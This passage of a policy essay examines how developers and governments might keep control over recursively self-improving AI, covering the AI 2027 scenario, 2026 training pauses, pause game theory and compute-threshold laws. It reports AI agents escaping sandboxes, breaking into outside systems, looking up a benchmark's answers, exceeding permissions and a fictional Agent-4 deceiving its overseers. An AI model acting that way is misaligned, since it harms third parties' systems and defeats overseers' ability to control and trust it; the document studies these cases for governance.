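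The handover is therefore a distinct act only if a developer makes it one. A developer could, for example, require a named person to examine and approve the design of every training run, including small runs within an agent's allowance. Somebody would then have to break or repeal the rule before agents could build a successor alone. Without such a rule, a developer may reach strong recursion the same way Anthropic reached its threshold.

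### The fork in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, contains the best-known account of a single decisive choice. By autumn 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human. Hundreds of thousands of copies do most of the company's research. Algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, and more chips for experiments would make progress faster still.

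OpenBrain's safety team finds suggestive but inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 has been deceiving the staff and plans to make its successor serve its own aims. A memo leaks to the press, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide what to do, knowing that a Chinese project is only a couple of months behind.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps Agent-4 at work. Staff make quick changes until the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs its successor. In the other, the committee slows down and restricts how the copies can communicate. Investigators find stronger evidence, and the company shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older, weaker models that it can understand better.

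This is a real human decision, because the committee has evidence that could lead it to refuse. The scene also shows that compute can limit growth without settling the question of control. A shortage of chips for experiments slows Agent-4, but the committee still faces a 50-fold speed-up.

But the committee meets only after the company has put Agent-4 to work internally, given it most of the research and let it begin work on a successor. It meets because monitoring happened to catch something and somebody leaked it. We can't learn from a scenario how likely that is. Eli Lifland (2026), one of the scenario's writers, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible instead of waiting for such a moment. He argues that a pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

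### How much progress fits between two reviews?

Faster research leaves people less time to notice problems. If three years' worth of progress fits into one year, a board that reviews the company's AI research every quarter has nine months' worth to review each time. With ten years' worth in one year, that rises to two and a half years' worth.

| Years of progress in one year | Progress between quarterly reviews | How often to review to see three months' progress each time |
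|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | every 3 months |
| 2 | 6 months | every 6 to 7 weeks |
| 3 | 9 months | every month |
| 10 | 2.5 years | every 9 days |

Even at the old pace of AI progress, a board that met every two and a half years would have seen nothing between a model that could barely write a working program and one that could do much of an engineer's job. The board could meet every nine days instead, but testers may need longer than that to examine a model. At Agent-4's pace, algorithms would advance by a year's worth of progress at the old pace while a committee took a week to decide.

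The alternative to faster reviews is slower research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei would like the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days.

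Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of recursive self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI, in which case six waits would add 84 days.

The effect of a fixed wait depends on how long a generation takes. If a developer needs 60 days to produce each new model, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 74 days and slows it by about a fifth. A 90-day wait would stretch it to 150 days and slow it by three fifths. Both slowdowns are upper limits, because the previous model can continue research during the wait. If better AI cut the 60 days to six, the 14-day wait would more than triple the cycle, to 20 days. A fixed wait therefore does little at today's pace, but the most extreme forms of takeoff require the time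 between generations to shrink towards zero, and a fixed wait prevents that.

A two-week wait before internal use also sets a date when that use can begin. Until then, testers know that the model isn't supposed to be working on its successor, and executives have to wait before assigning it that work. This makes the start of internal use easier to recognise as a decision, though it will still happen by default on day 15 unless somebody objects.

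Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises a more practical objection. Research on safety, security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides for itself which research that covers. Ball, who supports such research, notes that work on alignment and on understanding models from the inside can also improve the models' abilities. Because the boundary isn't sharp, a manager under pressure could describe much ordinary research as safety work.

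### Measurements that would show the choice

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects. Several correspond closely to the decisions that are easiest to miss.

A developer could track the share of its compute that goes to research agents, which would reveal growth even if each increase was small. It could record its AI systems' permissions and every change to them. It could also count how often it uses AI in high-stakes decisions, such as which large experiments to run, and measure how researchers spend their time. If staff spend fewer hours checking agents' work while the agents' output rises, human control is probably weakening, whatever the rules are.

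More checking doesn't necessarily catch more mistakes, so the paper also proposes re-examining work that reviewers passed to see how many errors they missed. A developer might even plant errors. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 in January and 40 of 100 in June, that would be good evidence that they no longer understood the work well enough to control it. These results would help interpret a rise in high-stakes decisions by AI, which is less worrying if reviewers still find nearly all the mistakes.

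The paper considers permission lists, staff time and the use of AI in important decisions the most feasible measures of oversight, so companies could start with those. It suggests that governments collect other measures in confidence, including the distribution of compute and incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions. Confidential reporting would partly address the worry that such figures help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting so much of METR's evidence. Developers would still have to report honestly, and officials would need enough expertise to interpret changes in the figures.

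Permission lists have an advantage over benchmark scores because someone has to change a permission before an agent can legitimately use it, while scores arrive after the research that produced them. The date staff get access to a new model is also easy to record and hard to misread.

Managers can receive any of these figures without having to decide anything. Suppose the share of experiments that agents run and nobody reviews rises from 10% to 70% over a year, and the safety team reports it every month. If managers have agreed beforehand to stop at 50% until an outside evaluator has examined the work, they will have to stop or openly break their own rule in the month the share reaches that level. Without such an agreement, they will receive 12 reports, each only slightly different from the last.

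## Have developers stopped or slowed when they had the chance?

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their most advanced work in 2026. Training stopped when the companies withdrew its chips, so people could still block a next step. But most of these halts followed a security incident, left much of the research running and ended within weeks. Anthropic's progress also sped up during the months when its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

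### The halts of 2026

The developer made the decision in every case. For example, when OpenAI held back its Astra model in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

| Date | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | What continued | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
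| Disclosed in July | An internal model got round its restrictions | OpenAI | Internal use of that model | Use of other models | After OpenAI built new safeguards |
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face | OpenAI | Research runs in which the best models could execute code or reach the internet | Other research, customer products | One workload at a time |
| Announced 18 August | The same break-in, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller runs, tests, other research, customer products | Smaller runs after two weeks, the largest on 28 August |
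| Announced 31 August | Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and the riskier training environments | Other training | Training environments after several weeks |
| 20 September | An agent in training reached the internet | OpenAI | That run, then all training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | Security testing, work with weaker models | 1 October, without internet access |
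| Reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra strayed beyond its permissions in internal tests | OpenAI | Its public release, planned for October | Development of the base model | No new release date reported |
| Announced 30 November | No incident | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models, and the start of the next model's training | Other research | Training due to start in January |

### Two weeks in August

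In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents used a software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

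OpenAI stopped any research run in which its best models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked the remaining workloads one by one. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It took these steps partly because of early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

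OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had discovered its part in the break-in on 20 July, so the hold probably lasted between ten days and just under six weeks. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the version OpenAI had already trained didn't have to wait for it. OpenAI released that version on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips.

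OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Researchers could therefore keep producing and testing ideas for the next model, and they may have made up some of the lost time if they had better ideas ready when the large run restarted.

OpenAI said that its new security work had come at "great cost" and delayed its leading research. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, so even the higher figure equals less than three hours of that spending. The estimate excludes the cost of the delay, which was presumably larger, but outsiders can't calculate it without knowing what share of OpenAI's chips the halt affected.

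OpenAI permanently moved some compute from research to oversight. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute used, so a cluster that could run 100 agents without monitoring can run about 83 with it. If better software cuts the compute needed to run an agent by a factor of 2.5 each year, as Tadepalli estimates, it makes up for this loss in about ten weeks.

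The monitoring rules also set conditions in advance for pausing work. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is therefore the default when the teams are unsure, and no executive has to argue for it. But the trigger is a security breach, so an agent that made research five times faster while staying within its permissions would not set it off.

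### An agent finds a way out

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes what led to it. On 20 September, an agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a tool that searched a stored copy of the web. When the tool returned irrelevant results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but this failed. It inferred that the question might come from BrowseComp, a public test of search skills, and looked for the answer in that test's data. It also found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot.

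That chatbot ran on somebody else's chips, so this was a minor case of an AI using compute that its developer hadn't granted. The agent was trying to complete its task, and nothing suggests that it was seeking more compute. Still, it got past a restriction that OpenAI had relied on in judging the training safe.

OpenAI ended that run and said it would not resume training the model involved. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Agents can't run experiments without tools, so this nearly stopped OpenAI's best models from working on their successors. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents, in which its agents went beyond their instructions on government websites. The company said it expected to have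 to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, resuming training and internal use after "11 days", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days are counted from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. It stopped everything else later, so the wider pause must have been shorter, perhaps less than a week.

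During the halt, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own research systems. (The halt must have exempted this testing, or OpenAI used less capable models for it.) The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. Business Standard reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models some limited connection. OpenAI fixed what they found and decided to train its leading models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

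According to The Tribune, OpenAI said the attacking agents had found no easy way onto the internet that its monitors would have missed. A more capable agent might still find a difficult one. Outsiders have little evidence for judging this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

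The August and September pauses add up to 25 days. If a developer working at twice its old pace stopped all research for 25 days, it would still make about 1.86 years' worth of progress at the old pace that year, instead of 2. OpenAI's pauses were only partial, so they probably slowed it less than that. They gave the company time for repairs, but were much too short to offset a doubling of the pace.

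### Refusals that followed tests

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that OpenAI's release approvals are more than a formality, because a test result led the company to withhold a product that customers would have paid for.

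Four weeks before this result, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never tried to reach forbidden targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of runs. If the next version of Astra then failed to stay in scope, one model's test results are weak evidence about its successor, and each generation needs a separate decision.

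But shelving the release did not end development of the base model, the network that further training turns into a product. OpenAI could train it differently and release the result under another name, or apply what it had learned to the next model. The decision may therefore have done little to slow self-improvement.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI made a decision more closely related to self-improvement, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. An internal model that could work autonomously, and had disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics, was getting round its restrictions to finish its assigned tasks. OpenAI took the model offline while building new safeguards. One employee, who posts as roon, wrote that this came "at expense to internal acceleration". If so, OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for safety before any release.

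Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI was right to take the model offline and to tell the public. But he worries that the company will keep patching individual failures while its models still tend to bypass restrictions whenever that helps them finish a task. Relying on patches would explain why the pauses were short. Engineers can patch a gap in a filter within days, but nobody knows how long it would take to remove the tendency to bypass restrictions, and a company that waited for that might have to stop for years.

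### Anthropic's delays

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks and the software in which models attempt them) for several weeks. Anthropic still kept advancing its leading models, and completed Models 3 and 4 in the same few months, according to The Indian Express.

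Halting hacking tests also differs from withholding compute from a training run. Halting the tests removes an immediate danger to other people's systems, but while testing is stopped, the developer learns less about what its next model can do.

Anthropic then began to treat the speed of research as a problem in itself. In its roadmap of 19 October, it promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that this gives the company an extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its models' weights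 against theft.

This is the clearest case of a developer withholding compute from a large training run before anything had gone wrong. Amodei said no safety or security risk had prompted the delay, and he called the setbacks to internal and commercial launches costly. Anthropic had sold its first shares to the public only 11 days earlier, so it had to answer to new investors for the cost.

However, Anthropic set a month for the run to begin without requiring any particular result first. Unless the January framework adds such a condition, the run will start late but was never at risk of being blocked. Research during the delay could also make up some of the lost time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, six weeks of research makes training about 14% more efficient, so a 100-day run could finish in 88 days and recover 12 of the 42 days lost. Anthropic could instead use the gain to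 train a more capable model in the original 100 days.

### Calls to slow down together

In June, Anthropic argued that developers should establish a way to slow or pause if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) also reports the company's warning that a slowdown by one developer could backfire if less cautious ones carried on. An open letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", also called for a slower pace.

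Amodei made the case at more length on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, since it didn't need anyone else's agreement.

Several rivals supported the call, including Google DeepMind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle or unsold, also disagreed with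 Amodei.

President Trump rejected the idea. Within days of the essay, he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and later that month he vowed never to "stifle" the technology. So developers who wanted a joint slowdown could not expect his administration to force unwilling companies to take part.

Amodei published his essay in the middle of METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, which ended with the finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while promoting good practice, and that its race encourages others to race too. Amodei replies in effect that the good practice spreads. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then take more interest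 in those practices. Altman's promise to admit evaluators fits that account, but a company gives up far less by making such a promise than by pausing.

We can't tell from Anthropic's call for a joint slowdown alone whether it meant what it said. A company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down, but believed that slowing alone would do harm, would have made the same call and kept going until the others agreed. So would a company that never intended to slow down. The November delay is better evidence, since Anthropic gave something up without waiting for its rivals.

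### Why pausing alone looks worse than pausing together

In a simple game theory version of the problem, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause or continue, and neither can see what the other is doing. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is a better outcome for that developer.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
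| **A continues** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Developers A and B both do best if both pause, because each values safety more than a temporary advantage. But a developer that pauses alone gets the worst outcome, since it loses its position and the dangerous system arrives anyway. A should therefore do whatever it expects B to do, because pausing gives A a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if B pauses, and continuing gives it 2 rather than 0 if B continues. Economists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

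The outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from pausing and 2 + p from continuing, so pausing is better only if p is above two thirds. Two developers who both want a pause will therefore continue if each thinks the other is only 50% likely to pause. A pause is harder to achieve with more developers. If A needs four rivals to pause and is 90% sure of each, independently, the chance that all four will pause is about 66%, just below the two-thirds threshold.

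Anthropic's warning about a one-sided slowdown corresponds to the 0 in the table. The company gave a similar reason when it revised its pause pledge in February. OpenAI has the same concern. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, speaks in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) of the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

But OpenAI twice paused alone, and Anthropic delayed a training run alone. These decisions don't fit the table, probably because it describes a long pause in which a rival could take the lead. A two-week pause does a company little harm, and another break-in might have brought OpenAI lawsuits and lost it customers, so even a selfish company could have had good reason to stop. The halts of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that a developer would stop alone for a year.

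### What could change the payoffs

A developer with a large lead loses less by pausing alone. If A would still be ahead after a pause, its payoff for pausing alone might rise from 0 to 1, and A would then need only an even chance of B following to make pausing worthwhile. If that payoff were above 2, A should pause whatever B does, and in this table B would then want to pause too.

Pausing uses up a lead, though. If B is six months behind A and keeps working, A can pause for about six months before B catches up, or three if B doubles its pace. Mowshowitz argues that a company can set an example even from second place or a tie for first, and he says Amodei concedes this. If that is true, Anthropic would lose less by pausing alone than its warning implies.

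Verification can help even if the developers are less well-meaning than the table assumes. If continuing while the other pauses is worth 5 instead of 3, because the developer that continues takes the market, each does better by continuing whatever the other does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting each other is no longer enough to make both pause. But suppose they agree to pause for 12 months, each payoff counts once per month, and either will resume on catching the other cheating. A developer that keeps to the agreement gets 48 over the year. One that cheats gets 60 if nobody notices. If its rival finds out after two months, it gets 10 for those months and 20 for the other ten, a total of 30. Cheating yields more than keeping to the agreement only if it stays hidden for more than eight months.

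Embedded evaluators could provide this kind of assurance. They would work inside a company with continuing access, so they could check whether a training run had stopped and whether its chips had gone to other research. In a statement in ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish says METR's assessment of Anthropic was a separate project but a good illustration of what such access can achieve. In that assessment, however, Anthropic could redact whatever was not already public. To reassure a rival, evaluators would need the right to publish at least that a pause had begun or ended.

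OpenAI's September pause shows how much that right could matter. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October. A rival that had paused to match OpenAI and relied on its public statements would have been pausing alone for 22 days without knowing it.

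## Can limits on compute be made into a reliable checkpoint?

The developers themselves decided on all the halts of 2026 and when to end them. A government that wanted to make a developer stop would need something it could measure and withhold. Lawmakers have mostly chosen compute because officials can count chips, unlike ideas. So far, the laws in the EU, California and New York use compute to decide who has to report to the authorities, but none of them lets an official refuse a training run.

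### Why regulators count chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two reasons for regulating AI through compute: the most advanced systems need a lot of it, and a society could probably monitor and restrict it. The second reason depends on four features that data and algorithms lack. Compute is detectable, because a large data centre is hard to hide. It is excludable, because one company's chips are not available to another. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, a few firms control key steps in chipmaking, so a government can influence much of the supply through them.

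For example, a developer that wants to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days needs about 29,000 Nvidia H100s, if they run at 40% of their top speed. The chips, cooling and other equipment together draw roughly 40 megawatts. The developer needs a seller for the chips and a supplier for the electricity.

The paper compares compute to uranium. The comparison is useful up to a point, but the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year, and the uranium needed for a bomb does not.

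Many developers rent their chips, so cloud companies could do some of the checking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes four roles for them: protecting valuable models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. This would be more precise than export controls, because a cloud company can cut off one customer's access, whereas a government can't easily take back a chip once it has been sold. Oversight by cloud companies works less well when the cloud company is also the developer.

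American export controls have since shown how hard it is to exclude a determined buyer. Chinese firms that couldn't buy the best chips had been able to rent them in overseas data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China, including on these data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. If China catches up sooner than he expects, Washington will have less control over the world's compute.

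Regulators also now have clearer reason to watch more than training runs. Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that Anthropic's software engineering, experiment design and data generation all run on inference compute, which every leading developer has expanded enormously. Outsiders also know less about training runs than they used to. Chan and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for initial training.

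### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Officials may learn about such a model before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate the compute before a large run, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. A developer that expects to exceed the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks or risk a fine, but it doesn't have to wait for permission to start training.

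The Act's treatment of internal deployment is less clear. Its duties fall on developers that place a model on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes some internal use, such as in processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", so a model that writes the code behind a company's chatbot might count. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. A company that used a model only to design its successor, and never meant to release it, could argue that the duties don't apply. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice might have to settle the question.

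The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the law by training a model in stages. The definition doesn't mention trial runs or the compute that runs research agents.

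California's law covers internal deployment more directly than the EU's. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks unsupervised, or evading control. A doubling in the pace of research doesn't count, so a developer could go through the early part of a takeoff with nothing to report.

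According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill requires developers to explain how they manage these risks but sets no particular standards for doing so. Developers must follow the procedures they publish, and the state can seek penalties if they don't. A promise to pause could therefore become enforceable in California if a developer wrote it into those procedures. The developer could still remove the promise, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

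New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It resembles California's law and has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident rather than California's usual 15 days. Neither law requires approval before a run. Illinois has adopted a law on audits, which could help officials judge whether a developer's reports are true. But auditors examine work a company has already done, and an unfavorable audit doesn't by itself stop the next run.

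### A voluntary accord and a dialogue

The US federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Nvidia could refuse to sell chips to a company that broke its promises, but the accord can't force it to.

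A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Plans include sharing ways to test AI and setting up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These measures could help each government understand the other's worries, but they don't limit anyone's compute.

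Bessent said that when Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. VOA also quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Since the two governments haven't put this broad principle in writing, they seem unlikely to start inspecting each other's data centres soon.

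### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose a legislature decides that models of a certain ability are dangerous. Training one takes 10^26 operations, so the legislature sets its threshold there. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for that ability threefold each year, after two years a developer needs only a ninth as much, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. If they cut it tenfold each year, the developer needs 10^24 operations by then.

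| Years after the law | Operations needed, falling threefold a year | H100s for a 100-day run | Operations needed, falling tenfold a year | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 10^25 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 10^24 | 290 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 10^23 | 29 |

After two years, a model as capable as the one that worried the legislature can be built with far less compute than the threshold, so its developer has no duty to report it. The chips are also harder to find. A cluster of 29,000 needs its own large power supply, but 290 draw less than half a megawatt and could run in an ordinary commercial building.

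The threshold would still catch the leading developers as long as they kept increasing the size of their training runs. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times California's threshold. The first models to fall outside the law would probably come from companies further behind. If efficiency tripled each year, another developer could match Grok 4's ability with fewer than 10^26 operations after about 18 months. If it rose tenfold each year, that would take a little over eight months.

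Self-improvement creates the same problem inside a leading company. California's duties apply to models above the threshold, so if agents found a way to train a better model with a tenth of the compute, that model could be exempt even though its weaker predecessor was covered.

The threshold might go out of date more slowly than the table suggests. Many past algorithmic gains were largest at large scale, so a developer with a few hundred chips may benefit less than a leading one. But newer chips do more work than an H100, so a developer would need fewer of them.

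A legislature could lower the threshold each year. But if the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 10^23 after three years, a level the European Commission associates with models of only about a billion parameters. The law would then cover any university group that could use 29 chips for 100 days. Most of these groups would have no plans to build a self-improving AI, and officials would be very unlikely to find them all.

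The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", which could mean raising them. The Act is concerned with models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission doesn't take that to mean a fixed level of ability. As the best models improve, a model that would have counted as high-risk in 2026 might no longer do so. That makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but not if it comes from a particular ability, such as doing AI research without people. The Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities or impact, however much compute it took, but only if it knows the model exists.

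### Limiting the compute of research agents

A rule aimed directly at self-improvement could cap the share of a developer's chips used to run AI agents that do AI research. The developer would label each job by its purpose, and the software that assigns jobs to chips would reject any job that would push the share over the cap.

*递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, sets out a five-level plan that includes control over key resources. Ordinary AI help with research would need no special permission. An AI that formed its own hypotheses and changed its own structure would have limited resources and undergo outside tests. One that did most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. The plan would in principle ban unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement, and any experiments on it would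 undergo joint international evaluation.

However, capping the share of a developer's chips that agents can use does not cap how much research they can do. Suppose agents always use 5% of the chips, but both their efficiency and the developer's total number of chips grow 2.5-fold a year. After two years, the agents can do 39 times as much work without exceeding the cap. To hold their work constant, the regulator would have to keep reducing the number of chips they can use. That would require good estimates of their efficiency, which might have to come from the developer.

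A cap on agents would also achieve little if experiments are the bottleneck, so a regulator that doesn't know how easily agents' labour can replace compute would be safer capping both agents and compute.

Ball opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, and worries that such restrictions would delay new medicines and materials. He would instead require embedded evaluators, audits and disclosure of worrying incidents. A cap could exempt agents that monitor other agents. These are fairly easy to separate because they mostly read records and don't need permission to train a model. Medical researchers could keep using existing models, but they would wait longer for better ones, and some patients would wait longer for treatment. Whether a cap is worth these delays depends on how dangerous faster self-improvement would be, and the cap's supporters and opponents disagree about that.

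### Approval before a large run

Lawmakers could instead require a licence for each large training run. The developer would submit its compute estimate, test results and a plan for supervising the new model. Until the regulator approved, the developer couldn't start the run and cloud companies couldn't rent it the chips. The EU already asks for the compute estimate at about the time a licensing system would need it, so the main addition would be the power to refuse a run.

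A regulator can't test a model before the training run that creates it. It might therefore approve nearly all runs for lack of evidence against them, or refuse useful ones out of caution. It could partly avoid this by basing its decision on the previous model's behavior. For example, if that model had evaded monitoring during internal use, the regulator could refuse a larger run until the developer had fixed the problem and outsiders had checked the fix. It could then require a second approval before internal deployment, based on tests of the new model.

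Requiring a licence would put a real human decision before a large training run, provided the regulator was willing to refuse. It would be much less useful if the next advance came from agents training an existing model further on a small number of chips. The licence could count this additional training towards the model's total compute, as California's definition does, but a new and more efficient model might never reach the compute threshold.

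Reviews need not delay research much if developers plan their runs far ahead. If planning takes 90 days and a review takes 60, the two can happen at the same time. If AI agents cut planning to ten days, the same review adds 50 days. The delay would therefore be longest when research was moving fastest. A supporter of licences would see that as an advantage, but a developer with an unlicensed rival abroad would see it as a reason to move its own run abroad.

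### Reports on where the compute goes

A developer could also report how it divides its compute among training, experiments, customers and its own agents. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues consider this fairly feasible because companies already track compute closely to control costs. Classifying each job is the hard part, though software could help. They suggest comparing the inference compute a company uses internally with the amount it uses for customers. If both double, the company may just be growing, but if only internal use doubles, its research is probably becoming more automated.

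A report on automation doesn't stop anything by itself, and it may arrive too late. AI might take over most research tasks without speeding up overall progress much, because people would still have to choose the research direction. If AI then learned to do that too, progress could speed up dramatically while the measures of automation hardly changed. Regulators would do better to look closer when AI agents' share of research tasks rises steadily than to wait for a sudden jump.

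Companies could also understate how much they had automated. Cloud providers' records would help check the total, and outside auditors could examine a sample of jobs. Officials would have to rely more on the auditors when a developer owns its data centres.

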